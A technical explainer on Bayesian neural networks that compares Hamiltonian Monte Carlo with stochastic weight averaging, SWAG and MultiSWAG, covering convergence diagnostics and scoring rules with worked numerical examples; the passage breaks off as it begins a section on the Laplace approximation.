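# Stochastic weight averaging as an approximate Bayesian posterior, compared with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

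## Posterior uncertainty, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and how predictions are scored

A neural network uses a long list of numbers, its weights, to turn an input, such as a photograph, into a prediction. Ordinary training ends with one setting of the weights, but many other settings would usually fit the training data about as well, and they can disagree about inputs unlike any in the data. Bayesian statistics keeps a probability distribution over all the settings, called the posterior, and averages predictions over it. The spread of those predictions is a measure of how unsure one should be.

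For networks of any useful size, nobody can compute that average exactly. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method from physics, draws weights from the posterior itself but takes a great deal of computation. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) and its extension SWA-Gaussian (SWAG) reuse the weights that a training run passes through near its end, which takes little more computation than training once. Whether SWA and SWAG give the same uncertainty as HMC depends on which of two standards is used, and people often confuse them. The first is that the predictions' stated confidence matches how often they are right, and the second is that the predictions match those of the true posterior.

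### Likelihood, prior and posterior

Write $w$ for the weights and $D$ for the training data. The likelihood $p(D\mid w)$ is the probability that the network with weights $w$ gives to the data that actually turned up. The prior $p(w)$ is a distribution over weights that the modeller picks before seeing any data. The standard pick is a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance for every weight. Chang (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Networks*, puts its popularity down to mathematical convenience, and adds that individual weights have no intuitive meaning anyway, so it is hard to hold real beliefs about them. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

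$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

The denominator is an integral over every possible setting of the weights, which makes the exact posterior intractable. But it does not depend on $w$, so methods that need only ratios of posterior densities or gradients of their logarithm, such as HMC, can ignore it.

Two single points matter as well. The maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) is the setting that makes $p(D\mid w)$ largest, and the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution makes the product $p(D\mid w)\,p(w)$ largest. With a normal prior the MAP solution is what one gets by training with a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which practitioners do routinely without thinking of it as Bayesian. Either way the result is one network. The Bayesian model average uses all of them, in proportion to their posterior probability:

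$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw\;\approx\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}p(y\mid x,w_i)$$

The approximation on the right holds when $w_1,\dots,w_M$ are draws from the posterior. This is why samples are enough.

The average over the posterior combines two kinds of uncertainty. *Benchmarking Bayesian neural networks and evaluation metrics for regression tasks* (Staber and Da Veiga, 2022) models each observation as an unknown function of the input plus random noise. The noise would remain even if the function were known. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about the function, and more data would reduce it. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of a prediction is $\sigma^2$ plus the variance of the networks' outputs across the posterior, and a single trained network supplies only the noise term.

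In classification the difference is easier to miss. Suppose the model average gives a photograph a 50% chance of showing a cat. Every network in the average may have predicted 50% because the photograph is blurred, or half may have predicted 99% and half 1% because the training data contained nothing like it. The average is the same in both cases, but only the second requires more training data.

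### How the posterior narrows with more data

A model with one parameter shows the mechanics without any approximation. Suppose each of $N$ measurements equals an unknown number $\theta$ plus normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the prior for $\theta$ is normal with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. The posterior is then normal too, with

$$\text{variance}=\frac{1}{1/\tau^2+N/\sigma^2},\qquad \text{mean}=\frac{N}{N+\sigma^2/\tau^2}\,\bar y$$

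where $\bar y$ is the average of the measurements. The MLE is $\bar y$ itself. The MAP solution equals the posterior mean, since a normal distribution peaks at its mean, and it sits somewhere between $\bar y$ and zero. Take $\sigma^2=4$ and $\tau^2=1$:

| Measurements $N$ | Posterior variance | $\sigma^2/N$ | Weight on $\bar y$ | Variance of the next measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 4.000 | 20% | 4.80 |
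| 4 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 50% | 4.50 |
| 20 | 0.167 | 0.200 | 83% | 4.17 |
| 100 | 0.038 | 0.040 | 96% | 4.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 99.6% | 4.00 |

Once $N$ is well above four, the posterior variance is close to $\sigma^2/N$, so ten times as much data reduces it to about a tenth. When $N$ is smaller, the prior strongly affects the result, because here it counts for as much as four measurements. Widening the prior variance from 1 to 100 multiplies the posterior variance by almost five when $N$ is 1, but raises it by only about 4% when $N$ is 100. The last column never falls below 4 because that is the variance of the noise, which more data doesn't reduce.

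Networks follow this rule only in part, because the $1/N$ decline assumes that each new data point carries information about the parameter. A large network has many combinations of weights that the data hardly constrain, and in those directions the posterior stays about as wide as the prior. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on image and text classifiers and found that most individual weights had a posterior spread close to their prior spread. So even when a network trains on tens of thousands of examples, most of its weights can resemble the "small $N$" rows of the table.

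### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, step by step

HMC belongs to the family of Markov chain Monte Carlo methods, which wander through the space of parameters by a rule that makes the time spent in each region proportional, in the long run, to that region's probability. Four physicists introduced it in 1987 for simulations of quantum chromodynamics. Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, who had brought the method into statistics through his own work on neural networks, explains it with a frictionless puck sliding over a surface of varying height. The puck's position is the weight vector. The height of the surface, its potential energy, is

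$$U(w)=-\log\big[p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\big]$$

so valleys are regions of high posterior probability. The puck also has a momentum $r$, with one component per weight. The momentum means nothing statistically and is there to keep the puck moving. The total energy is $H(w,r)=U(w)+\tfrac12\lVert r\rVert^2$. One iteration goes like this:

1. Draw a fresh momentum $r$ at random from a standard normal distribution.
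2. Simulate the motion for $L$ "leapfrog" steps of size $\varepsilon$. Each step applies three updates in turn: $r\leftarrow r-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(w)$, then $w\leftarrow w+\varepsilon r$, then $r\leftarrow r-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(w)$ again, with the gradient taken at the new $w$.
3. Compare the energy at the end with the energy at the start. Accept the new weights with probability $\min\big(1,\,e^{H_{\text{start}}-H_{\text{end}}}\big)$. After a rejection the old weights count once more as a sample.
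4. Throw the momentum away and go back to the first step.

A single leapfrog step can be worked by hand. Suppose the posterior is a standard normal for one weight, so that $U(w)=w^2/2$ and the gradient is $w$. The step starts at $w=0$ with momentum $r=1$ and step size $\varepsilon=0.3$. The first half-step leaves $r$ at 1, the weight moves to 0.3, and the second half-step lowers $r$ to 0.955. The energy rises from 0.5 to 0.5010, which gives an acceptance probability of 99.9%. Exact motion would conserve the energy, so every proposal would be accepted. The error comes from using discrete time steps, and it grows with the step size. In a two-dimensional example from Neal, a path of 25 steps ended with an energy error of 0.41, which gives an acceptance probability of 66%.

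The accept-or-reject step removes the effect of that error on the long-run distribution. Leapfrog motion is reversible and preserves volume, so the chance of starting in a small region A and moving to B is proportional to $e^{-H_A}\min(1,e^{H_A-H_B})$, where $H_A$ and $H_B$ are the total energies in the two regions. This equals the smaller of $e^{-H_A}$ and $e^{-H_B}$, which is the same for a move from B to A. Moves between any two regions therefore balance, so weights that already follow the posterior continue to follow it. Redrawing the momentum changes the total energy. If the total energy stayed fixed, the puck could not reach parts of the posterior where the potential energy exceeds it.

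HMC's advantage over simpler samplers is that it travels farther between samples. A random-walk sampler takes small steps in random directions and mostly retraces its path, while an HMC path keeps going one way for many steps. Hoffman and Gelman (2011), in *The No-U-Turn Sampler*, give the computation needed for one independent sample in $d$ dimensions as roughly proportional to $d^{5/4}$ for HMC and $d^2$ for a random walk. With a million weights, the random walk needs about 30,000 times as much computation, ignoring constant factors.

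Most of the computation goes into the gradient. $U$ contains the likelihood of all the data, so every leapfrog step needs a pass through the entire training set, whereas a step of ordinary training uses only a small random batch. Stochastic-gradient samplers use batches and skip the accept-or-reject step. Staber and Da Veiga note that this reduces computation but introduces a bias that does not go away however long the samplers run.

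The user also has to choose the step size $\varepsilon$ and the number of steps per path $L$. If the steps are too large, the energy errors grow and most proposals are rejected, while steps that are too small waste computation on tiny movements. With too few steps per path, the sampler falls back into a random walk. With too many, the path loops back towards its start, and in unlucky cases it returns there every time, so the chain never explores the distribution. Neal suggests preventing this last problem by varying $\varepsilon$ or $L$ at random within a small range.

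The No-U-Turn Sampler of Hoffman and Gelman sets both the path length and the step size automatically. It extends the path until the momentum points back towards the starting position. Just stopping there would break reversibility, so the algorithm repeatedly doubles the path, forwards or backwards in time at random, and then picks the next sample from the points visited in a way that keeps moves between any two points equally frequent in both directions. A separate routine tunes the step size, but the sampler still needs gradients computed on the full dataset. *Towards practical PDMP sampling* (2025) credits the version in Stan, a widely used statistics program, with making HMC the usual choice for general posterior sampling.

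### Burn-in, multiple chains and R-hat

A chain starts at an arbitrary point, often far from most of the posterior mass. Analysts discard the early iterations, called the burn-in, so that the starting point does not bias the results. They also run several chains from different starting points, because a single chain can appear to have converged when it has explored only one region of the distribution.

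R-hat turns the comparison between chains into a number. For any quantity of interest, let $W$ be the average variance within a chain of $n$ draws and $V$ the variance of the chains' means. Then

$$\hat R=\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}+\frac{V}{W}}$$

If the chains all cover the same distribution, $V$ is tiny and R-hat is close to 1. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, recommend at least four chains and a threshold of 1.01 instead of the older 1.1. For long chains, an R-hat of 1.01 means that the variance between chain means is about 2% of the variance within chains, compared with 21% at 1.1. They split each chain in half and treat the halves as separate chains to catch slow drift. They also replace the raw values with ranks, because the older statistic could miss a chain with the wrong variance. Finally, they recommend an effective sample size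 above 400, which means that the correlated draws carry as much information as more than 400 independent draws. Izmailov and colleagues use a variant of R-hat without the square root, so these thresholds do not apply exactly to their values.

R-hat can be computed on a network's weights or on its predictions, and the predictions are usually the more relevant check. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weight vector but not the predictions, so chains with different weights can still produce similar predictions.

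A good R-hat doesn't prove that the chains have explored the whole posterior. HMC samples are guaranteed to follow the posterior only as the number of iterations goes to infinity, and Vehtari and colleagues warn that strong guarantees after finite time are rare. *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) describes HMC as a local sampler that is efficient within a basin of the posterior but unreliable at crossing the barriers between basins. If every chain misses the same basin, the chains can still agree with each other. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that, in principle, most of the posterior's mass could lie somewhere none of their chains found. For a large network, HMC provides the best available reference, but its samples may not represent the exact posterior.

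### Scores for predictions

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of test data is the most common score for probabilistic predictions:

$$\text{NLL}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x_i,D)$$

A lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) is better, and many papers report the same number with the opposite sign as test log-likelihood. The NLL is 0.22 when a model gives the correct class 80% probability and 4.6 when it gives 1%. Fortuin, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2021) point out in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* that NLL is a proper scoring rule, meaning that no forecaster can expect to improve the score by reporting something other than the true probabilities. NLL depends on both accuracy and suitable confidence, so it cannot be used alone to tell which of the two a method is good at.

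Calibration isolates the confidence part. In the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_K$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{|B_k|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_k)-\text{conf}(B_k)\big|$$

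Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of the time were badly overconfident, but *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some newer families are both accurate and well calibrated. ECE should be reported alongside accuracy or NLL, because a useless classifier can have an ECE of zero. For example, a classifier that always answers "cat, 50%" achieves this on a test set with equal numbers of cats and dogs.

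For regression, the counterpart is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals. A method's 95% intervals should contain 95% of them. Staber and Da Veiga distinguish three versions. The common one, prediction-interval coverage, is computed over test points for a fixed training set. Marginal coverage also averages over new training sets, and conditional coverage is assessed at each particular input. Prediction-interval coverage can make a method look better than it is. In one of their experiments with a stochastic-gradient sampler, it varied a great deal between training sets and was quite often near the target, although marginal coverage was far below it. Coverage also doesn't account for interval width, and a wide enough interval covers everything.

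The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades a whole predictive distribution for a number. If $F$ is the forecast's cumulative distribution function and $y$ the outcome, then

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1[z\ge y]\big)^2dz=\mathbb E|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E|X-X'|$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. Lower is better, the units are those of $y$, and for a forecast that is a single point the score reduces to the absolute error. It is much more forgiving of overconfidence than NLL. Take a normal forecast that misses by 5. With a stated standard deviation of 1, the CRPS is 4.4 and the NLL 13.4. With a stated standard deviation of 0.1, the CRPS rises only to 4.9, and the NLL jumps to about 1,249. A ranking of methods can easily flip between the two.

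All of these compare predictions with outcomes. Izmailov and colleagues use two others that compare one predictive distribution $q$ with a reference $\hat p$, in their case the one from HMC, and never look at the true labels. Agreement is the share of test inputs for which $q$ and $\hat p$ have the same most probable class. Total variation looks at the full set of probabilities:

$$\text{TV}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac12\sum_{j}\big|\hat p(y=j\mid x_i)-q(y=j\mid x_i)\big|$$

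Total variation runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for no overlap. If the reference gives a cat 60% and a dog 40%, and the other method gives 90% and 10%, they agree on the class but their total variation is 0.3. Staber and Da Veiga use a different distance for the same purpose, the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two sets of samples and is zero only when they come from the same distribution. The samples can be weights or the functions they produce.

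### Why calibration and closeness to the posterior come apart

A method can be well calibrated without approximating a posterior. Guo and colleagues corrected most of the overconfidence they found with temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's raw outputs by one number fitted on held-out data and does not represent uncertainty about the weights.

A less accurate approximation to the posterior can also score better, because even the exact posterior depends on a model and prior that may be wrong. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) explain in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* that, apart from a constant, the expected NLL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch, from the predictive distribution to the process that generated the data. That quantity does not depend on the exact posterior. If the model is wrong, an error in approximating the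 posterior can improve the score by cancelling part of the model's error.

*Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) shows that a worse approximation to the posterior can have a better negative log-likelihood (NLL). The example uses a small network and training data with a gap between −1 and 1. HMC gave wide uncertainty in the gap, which is correct for that network and prior. An approximation that needed less computation gave the same mean prediction but far too little uncertainty. It had the better NLL, 0.25 against 0.42 for HMC, because the true curve happened to run smoothly through the gap, close to the mean.

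Deshpande and colleagues show that the opposite error, an approximation that is too wide, can improve the score. They fitted a straight line to 100 points with a model that understated the noise, a case where a formula gives the exact posterior. Approximations that were much too wide scored better than the exact posterior because their extra width made up for the understated noise. The exact 95% interval for the slope was 0.63 to 1.07. The best-scoring approximation gave −0.29 to 1.99, which includes zero, so anyone relying on it would not have concluded that the slope differed from zero. They also used SWAG to fit a straight-line model to curved data at five learning rates, and it overestimated the posterior variance at all five. Tuning the learning rate by held-out score, which they note resembles what people do in practice, can therefore make SWAG a worse approximation of the posterior.

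Benchmark scores are a better guide to how faithfully a method approximates the posterior when the model suits the data. On a second dataset, which Yao and colleagues built so that the prior uncertainty matched the variation in the data, HMC had the lowest squared error and tied for the best coverage, and the scores were a reasonable though imperfect guide to each method's faithfulness. Even there, HMC's 95% intervals contained only 86% of the test points. With a large network and real data, nobody knows whether the model suits the data, and a good score alone cannot settle it. Measured calibration may be enough for predictions on more data of the same kind, but judging how far to trust a network in a gap in its data requires something closer to the posterior and some reason to believe the prior.

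## How weights collected during training become posterior samples

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses its computation to produce a sequence of weight vectors. Ordinary training also produces such a sequence but keeps only the last vector. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, repeatedly picks a random batch of data, computes the gradient of the loss on that batch, and moves the weights a short step downhill. The learning rate sets the length of the step. Each batch gives a slightly different gradient, so unless the learning rate shrinks towards zero, the weights keep moving, and late in training they wander around a region of good solutions.

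SWA and SWAG use iterates, which are the weights recorded as they change during training. Whether the iterates have the same spread as the posterior depends on the noise in the gradients, but the algorithms run the same way in either case.

### Stochastic weight averaging

Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, introduced SWA as a small change to the end of training:

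1. Train the network as usual, for the whole normal schedule or about three quarters of it.
2. Carry on with SGD, but keep the learning rate fairly high. It can be constant, or it can fall linearly over a cycle and then jump back up.
3. Record the weights at the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data) if the rate is constant, or at the lowest point of each cycle if it is cyclical.
4. Average the recorded weights, $w_{\text{SWA}}=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}w_i$. A running average is enough, so the $T$ vectors need not all stay in memory.
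5. If the network uses batch normalisation, pass the training data through the averaged network once more. Batch-normalisation layers rescale signals inside the network using stored means and standard deviations, and nobody has yet computed those for the averaged weights.

Statisticians have averaged the iterates of stochastic optimisers since the late 1980s, usually with a learning rate that decays to zero. SWA keeps the rate high so that the iterates keep exploring weight space.

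The individual iterates can be much worse than their average. In one experiment, Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues trained an image classifier from scratch at a constant learning rate of 0.05 on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes. The individual networks had an accuracy of about 65%, while the average of the networks from epoch 140 to epoch 300 reached 81.7%.

Their explanation is geometric. If the iterates come from a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, nearly all of them lie about $\sqrt d$ standard deviations from its centre. For a million weights, that is 1,000 standard deviations. The average of $T$ independent draws lies closer to the centre by a factor of $\sqrt T$, so averaging 160 of them would cut the distance to about a thirteenth. Real iterates are correlated, so averaging them reduces the distance by less.

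SWA has since spread beyond image classification. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) lists uses in semi-supervised learning, low-precision training and other areas. Most of these uses have nothing to do with uncertainty, and SWA alone does not estimate uncertainty about the weights. It produces one averaged network, which gives one prediction for each input, so there is no spread to measure. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026) therefore writes SWA as a distribution with all its probability on a single point.

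### Averaging weights, averaging predictions or fitting a distribution

The same recorded weights can be used in three ways. SWA averages them into one network and predicts with it. A snapshot ensemble averages the predictions of all the recorded networks, which in effect treats the recorded weights as posterior samples. SWAG fits a normal distribution to the recorded weights, draws new weights from it and averages the predictions of the resulting networks.

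Averaging weights and averaging predictions are closer than they look, at least when the iterates are close together. Let $f(w)$ be the probability that the network gives to some class, and let $\Delta_i=w_i-w_{\text{SWA}}$. To first order, each prediction differs from that of the averaged network by $\nabla f\cdot\Delta_i$. The $\Delta_i$ sum to zero, so these differences cancel in the average, and what remains is of second order:

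$$\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}f(w_i)-f(w_{\text{SWA}})\;\approx\;\frac{1}{2T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\Delta_i^{\top}\,\nabla^2 f\,\Delta_i$$

Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues compared the predictions of networks collected during training with a cyclical learning rate schedule. Consecutive networks gave the same label to at most 87% of test images, while a single network with their averaged weights agreed with their ensemble on 95%.

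But the second-order term is the part that matters for uncertainty. Suppose three iterates give a photograph raw scores of 2, 4 and 6 in favour of "cat", and the score is linear in the weights. The logistic function turns these scores into probabilities of 88.1%, 98.2% and 99.8%, which average 95.3%. The averaged network has a score of 4 and a probability of 98.2%. Both methods classify the photograph as "cat", but the ensemble assigns a 4.7% probability to that being wrong, while SWA assigns only 1.8%.

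The iterates already form an ensemble, but one practical reason to fit a distribution to them is that the user can then draw as many new weight vectors as they want without storing every iterate. Whether the fitted distribution also predicts better seems to depend on the network. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019), which introduced SWAG, compared it with an ensemble of the iterates it was fitted to. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble had a better negative log-likelihood (NLL) than SWAG for VGG-16 (0.898 against 0.948), but SWAG was well ahead for the larger PreResNet-164 (0.660 against 0.784).

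### The SWAG algorithm

SWAG collects its iterates exactly as SWA does, but records more about them. For each weight the algorithm keeps a running average of its value and another of its square. At the end of training these give the mean and a variance for every weight, with the squares taken weight by weight:

$$\bar w=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}w_i,\qquad \Sigma_{\text{diag}}=\text{diag}\big(\overline{w^2}-\bar w^2\big)$$

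The mean $\bar w$ is the SWA solution. A distribution with only these variances, which Maddox and colleagues call SWAG-Diagonal, treats all weights as independent, but the weights in a network are not. If two weights feed the same unit, raising one and lowering the other may leave the output almost unchanged, and the iterates will then tend to change the two weights in opposite directions.

Recording every such relationship is out of the question, since a million weights have about 500 billion pairwise covariances. SWAG instead keeps the last $K$ deviations, $D_i=w_i-\bar w_i$, where $\bar w_i$ is the running mean at the time, and stores them as the columns of a matrix $\hat D$. From this matrix comes a covariance that can represent joint movement in at most $K$ directions:

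$$\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}=\frac{1}{K-1}\hat D\hat D^{\top}$$

The approximate posterior is a normal distribution that uses half the sum of the two:

$$q(w)=\mathcal N\!\Big(\bar w,\;\tfrac12\big(\Sigma_{\text{diag}}+\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}\big)\Big)$$

The half is there because each part already includes the variance of every weight, so a plain sum would count it twice. To draw a new weight vector, the algorithm generates two lists of independent standard normal numbers, $z_1$ with one entry per weight and $z_2$ with one entry per stored deviation, and computes

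$$\tilde w=\bar w+\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{1/2}z_1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\,\hat D z_2$$

The first random term adds independent noise to each weight. The second adds a random combination of movements that the weights made together during training. Neither term requires the full covariance matrix.

Each draw needs its own batch-normalisation statistics, for the same reason that the SWA average does. Maddox and colleagues found that skipping this step made the NLL clearly worse. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, they recomputed the statistics for each draw from a random tenth of the training data. The final prediction is the unweighted average of the draws' predictions. In *Uncertainty Tube Visualization of Particle Trajectories*, Li, Ouermi and colleagues (2025) use SWAG on networks that predict how particles move through a fluid, and call the result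 a "virtual ensemble" from a single trained model.

### A worked example with two weights

Suppose a network has two weights and training records three iterates: (1.0, 2.0), (1.2, 1.8) and (0.8, 2.2). Their mean is (1, 2). When the first weight changes, the second changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, so their correlation is −1 and their sum is always 3.

For the diagonal part, the average square of the first weight is (1.00 + 1.44 + 0.64)/3 = 1.0267. Subtracting the squared mean leaves a variance of 0.0267, and the second weight has the same. For the low-rank part, the example measures deviations from the final mean, which keeps the arithmetic simple. They are (0, 0), (0.2, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.2). With $K=3$ the variances are 0.08/2 = 0.04 and the covariance is −0.04. Half the sum of the two matrices is

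$$\frac12\left[\begin{pmatrix}0.0267&0\\0&0.0267\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.04&-0.04\\-0.04&0.04\end{pmatrix}\right]=\begin{pmatrix}0.0333&-0.02\\-0.02&0.0333\end{pmatrix}$$

The correlation is now −0.02/0.0333 = −0.6.

| | Variance of each weight | Correlation | Variance of $w_1+w_2$ | Variance of $w_1-w_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterates | 0.040 | −1 | 0 | 0.160 |
| SWAG-Diagonal | 0.027 | 0 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
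| SWAG | 0.033 | −0.6 | 0.027 | 0.107 |

The formula weakens correlations because it halves the covariances, which only the low-rank part contains, while the diagonal part restores the variances to about their full size. When there are many iterates and the stored deviations are typical of the whole run, every correlation shrinks to about half its value. The result here is 0.6 because there are only three iterates and the two parts divide by different numbers, 3 and 2.

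With $z_1=(1,-0.5)$ and $z_2=(0.3,1,-0.5)$, the separate perturbations of the two weights are (0.115, −0.058), the joint perturbation is (0.15, −0.15), and the sampled weights are (1.265, 1.792). If the network's output for some input is $w_1+w_2$, this sample predicts 3.058, while every iterate predicts exactly 3. Across many samples, SWAG's predictions for that input scatter around 3 with a standard deviation of 0.16. For an input whose output is $w_1-w_2$, the standard deviation is 0.40 across the iterates but 0.33 under SWAG. So even if the iterates were perfect posterior samples, SWAG would be less certain than the posterior about some inputs and more certain about others.

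The published algorithm uses the running mean instead of the final mean. The three deviations are then (0, 0), (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.2, 0.2), and the correlation is −0.48. In long training runs, the running mean hardly changes by the time the last $K$ deviations are collected, so the two versions give nearly the same result. Implementations also differ in which mean they use, and Sørensen and colleagues measure deviations from the mean of the last iterates only.

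### What weight decay implies about the prior

Neither formula contains a prior. If SWAG approximates a posterior at all, the prior has to enter through the loss that SGD minimises, as weight decay, the penalty on squared weights that corresponds to a normal prior. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) shows that a penalty of $\frac{1}{2\gamma^2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ on the summed loss implies a prior variance of $\gamma^2$.

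Training software normally averages the loss over the $N$ training examples and adds $\lambda w$ to the gradient, which implies a prior variance of $\gamma^2=1/(N\lambda)$. With 50,000 images and a typical $\lambda$ of 0.0005, the prior standard deviation is 0.2. Wilson and Izmailov give a similar figure, 0.24, for a standard penalty in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020). Using the same $\lambda$ with only 500 examples widens the prior standard deviation to 2.

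With weight decay, SGD moves towards the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution, so the centre of the SWAG distribution resembles that solution but isn't identical to it. An SWA network often has a slightly higher training loss than a conventionally trained one, which Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues take as a sign that the average is not a local optimum. The loss rises more steeply on one side of the region than on the other, so the middle of the region is not its lowest point. The link to MAP also depends on the optimiser. Maddox and colleagues equate weight decay with an explicit penalty only for SGD without momentum (momentum carries over part of the previous step). With momentum, which nearly everyone uses, they describe the implied prior as vague.

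Without weight decay, the centre is near a maximum of the likelihood alone. The implied prior is flat, meaning that every setting of the weights is equally plausible, however large. No proper probability distribution has that shape, and for classifiers this also causes a practical problem. Once a network labels every training example correctly, multiplying its last layer by a larger number makes it more confident and raises the likelihood further, so no finite setting of the weights maximises the likelihood. The iterates drift towards larger weights, and their average depends on when training stops.

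Wilson and Izmailov tested how much the choice matters in practice by running SWAG with different prior variances and everything else fixed. For a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the NLL was poor when the prior was very narrow, best at a prior standard deviation of about 0.3, and still reasonable for much wider priors. The pattern was the same for two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset similar to CIFAR-100. The experiment only scored predictions, so it is weaker evidence about how the prior affects the spread.

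### Settings the user must choose

The learning rate during collection matters most. A higher rate makes the iterates wander farther, which widens the fitted distribution. But the posterior depends only on the data, the model and the prior, so its width doesn't change with the learning rate. At most one rate can give the right overall width, and the algorithm provides no way to identify it. Maddox and colleagues suggest choosing the rate by likelihood on held-out data. The straight-line experiment of Deshpande and colleagues showed that this can favour a worse approximation to the posterior.

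Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues found that the SWA average was usually most accurate when they collected weights at a learning rate between the highest and lowest of the conventional schedule. For example, the conventional schedule for their PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100 starts at 0.1 and ends at 0.001, and they collected weights at 0.05.

The number of iterates and the gap between them determine how much of the region the run covers. Iterates collected too early are still drifting away from the starting point, and SWAG includes that drift in its variance estimate. Iterates collected close together are nearly identical. Maddox and colleagues recorded one per epoch on the CIFAR datasets and four per epoch on ImageNet. For language models, they updated the average after every batch, which they found worked much better.

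SWAG can fail on small datasets. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) ran it on 50 random training sets of each size. With 30 synthetic examples, only 58% of the runs gave a usable result, while all did with 200 or more. The paper attributes the failures to weak and noisy gradients, which inflate the variance by letting the iterates wander instead of gathering near a solution.

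$K$ limits how many directions of joint movement the distribution can represent. Maddox and colleagues used 20 for image classifiers, and raising it to 140 made little difference to accuracy in the one network where they tried it. Accuracy is a weak test of the covariance, because SWA reaches the same accuracy without one. When $K$ is smaller than the number of iterates, the low-rank part of the covariance also covers less of training than the diagonal part. With 140 iterates and $K=20$, the diagonal variances include any slow drift over 140 epochs, but the low-rank part reflects only the last 20.

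The factor of one half can also be made adjustable. *Bayesian Generative Adversarial Networks via Gaussian Approximation for Tabular Data Synthesis* (2026) replaces it with an explicit scaling parameter. Maddox and colleagues tried several values and found that 0.5 worked best. *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (2026), which uses SWAG to help detect whether an example was in a model's training data, sets the variance scale to 2.0 and reports that further tuning can improve calibration. Its models are fine-tuned with low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a large network.

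| Setting | CIFAR (Maddox and colleagues) | ImageNet (Maddox and colleagues) | Low-rank adapters (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection learning rate | 0.01 or 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.000005 or 0.00003 |
| Start of collection | after epoch 160 of 300 | from a finished network, for 10 epochs | soon after validation loss levels off |
| Stored deviations $K$ | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Covariance scale | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
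| Draws for prediction | 30 | 30 | 15 |

Tuning the scale on held-out data carries the same risk as tuning the learning rate that way.

The number of draws is the easiest choice because it affects only the error in the average, not the distribution. For one CIFAR-100 network, Maddox and colleagues needed about three draws to match the NLL of SWA and about 30 for stable accuracy. More draws require more compute at prediction time.

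### MultiSWAG

All the iterates of one run usually stay in one basin, a connected region of good solutions, and a single normal distribution can't represent several. Wilson and Izmailov therefore proposed MultiSWAG. It trains $J$ networks from different random starts, fits a SWAG distribution to each and mixes them in equal parts:

$$q(w)=\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathcal N\big(\bar w^{(j)},\Sigma^{(j)}\big)$$

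In their experiments, they drew 20 networks from each component, so ten training runs gave an ensemble of 200. A deep ensemble is the special case in which each run contributes one trained network, with no spread around it. They also proposed MultiSWA, which averages the predictions of the $J$ SWA networks, so it needs only $J$ predictions per input.

The mixture is justified more by its effect on predictions than by its coverage of weight space. Two networks from the same basin often compute nearly the same function, so adding the second changes the average little. Predictions differ more between networks from different basins. The variance of MultiSWAG's predictions is the average variance within the components plus the variance between their mean predictions, and a single SWAG run omits the second term.

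MultiSWAG weights its runs equally for convenience, so a basin's weight depends on how often training from a random start ends up in it. A true posterior would weight each basin by the probability it contains, which depends on both the basin's width and how well it fits the data. The two weightings are not guaranteed to agree, and ten runs sample very few of a large network's basins.

### How the Laplace approximation differs

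The Laplace approximation is much older than SWAG and gives an answer of the same form, a normal distribution around a trained network. The difference lies in where the covariance comes from. Laplace takes it from the curvature, at the MAP solution, of the same $U(w)$ that serves as the potential energy in HMC:

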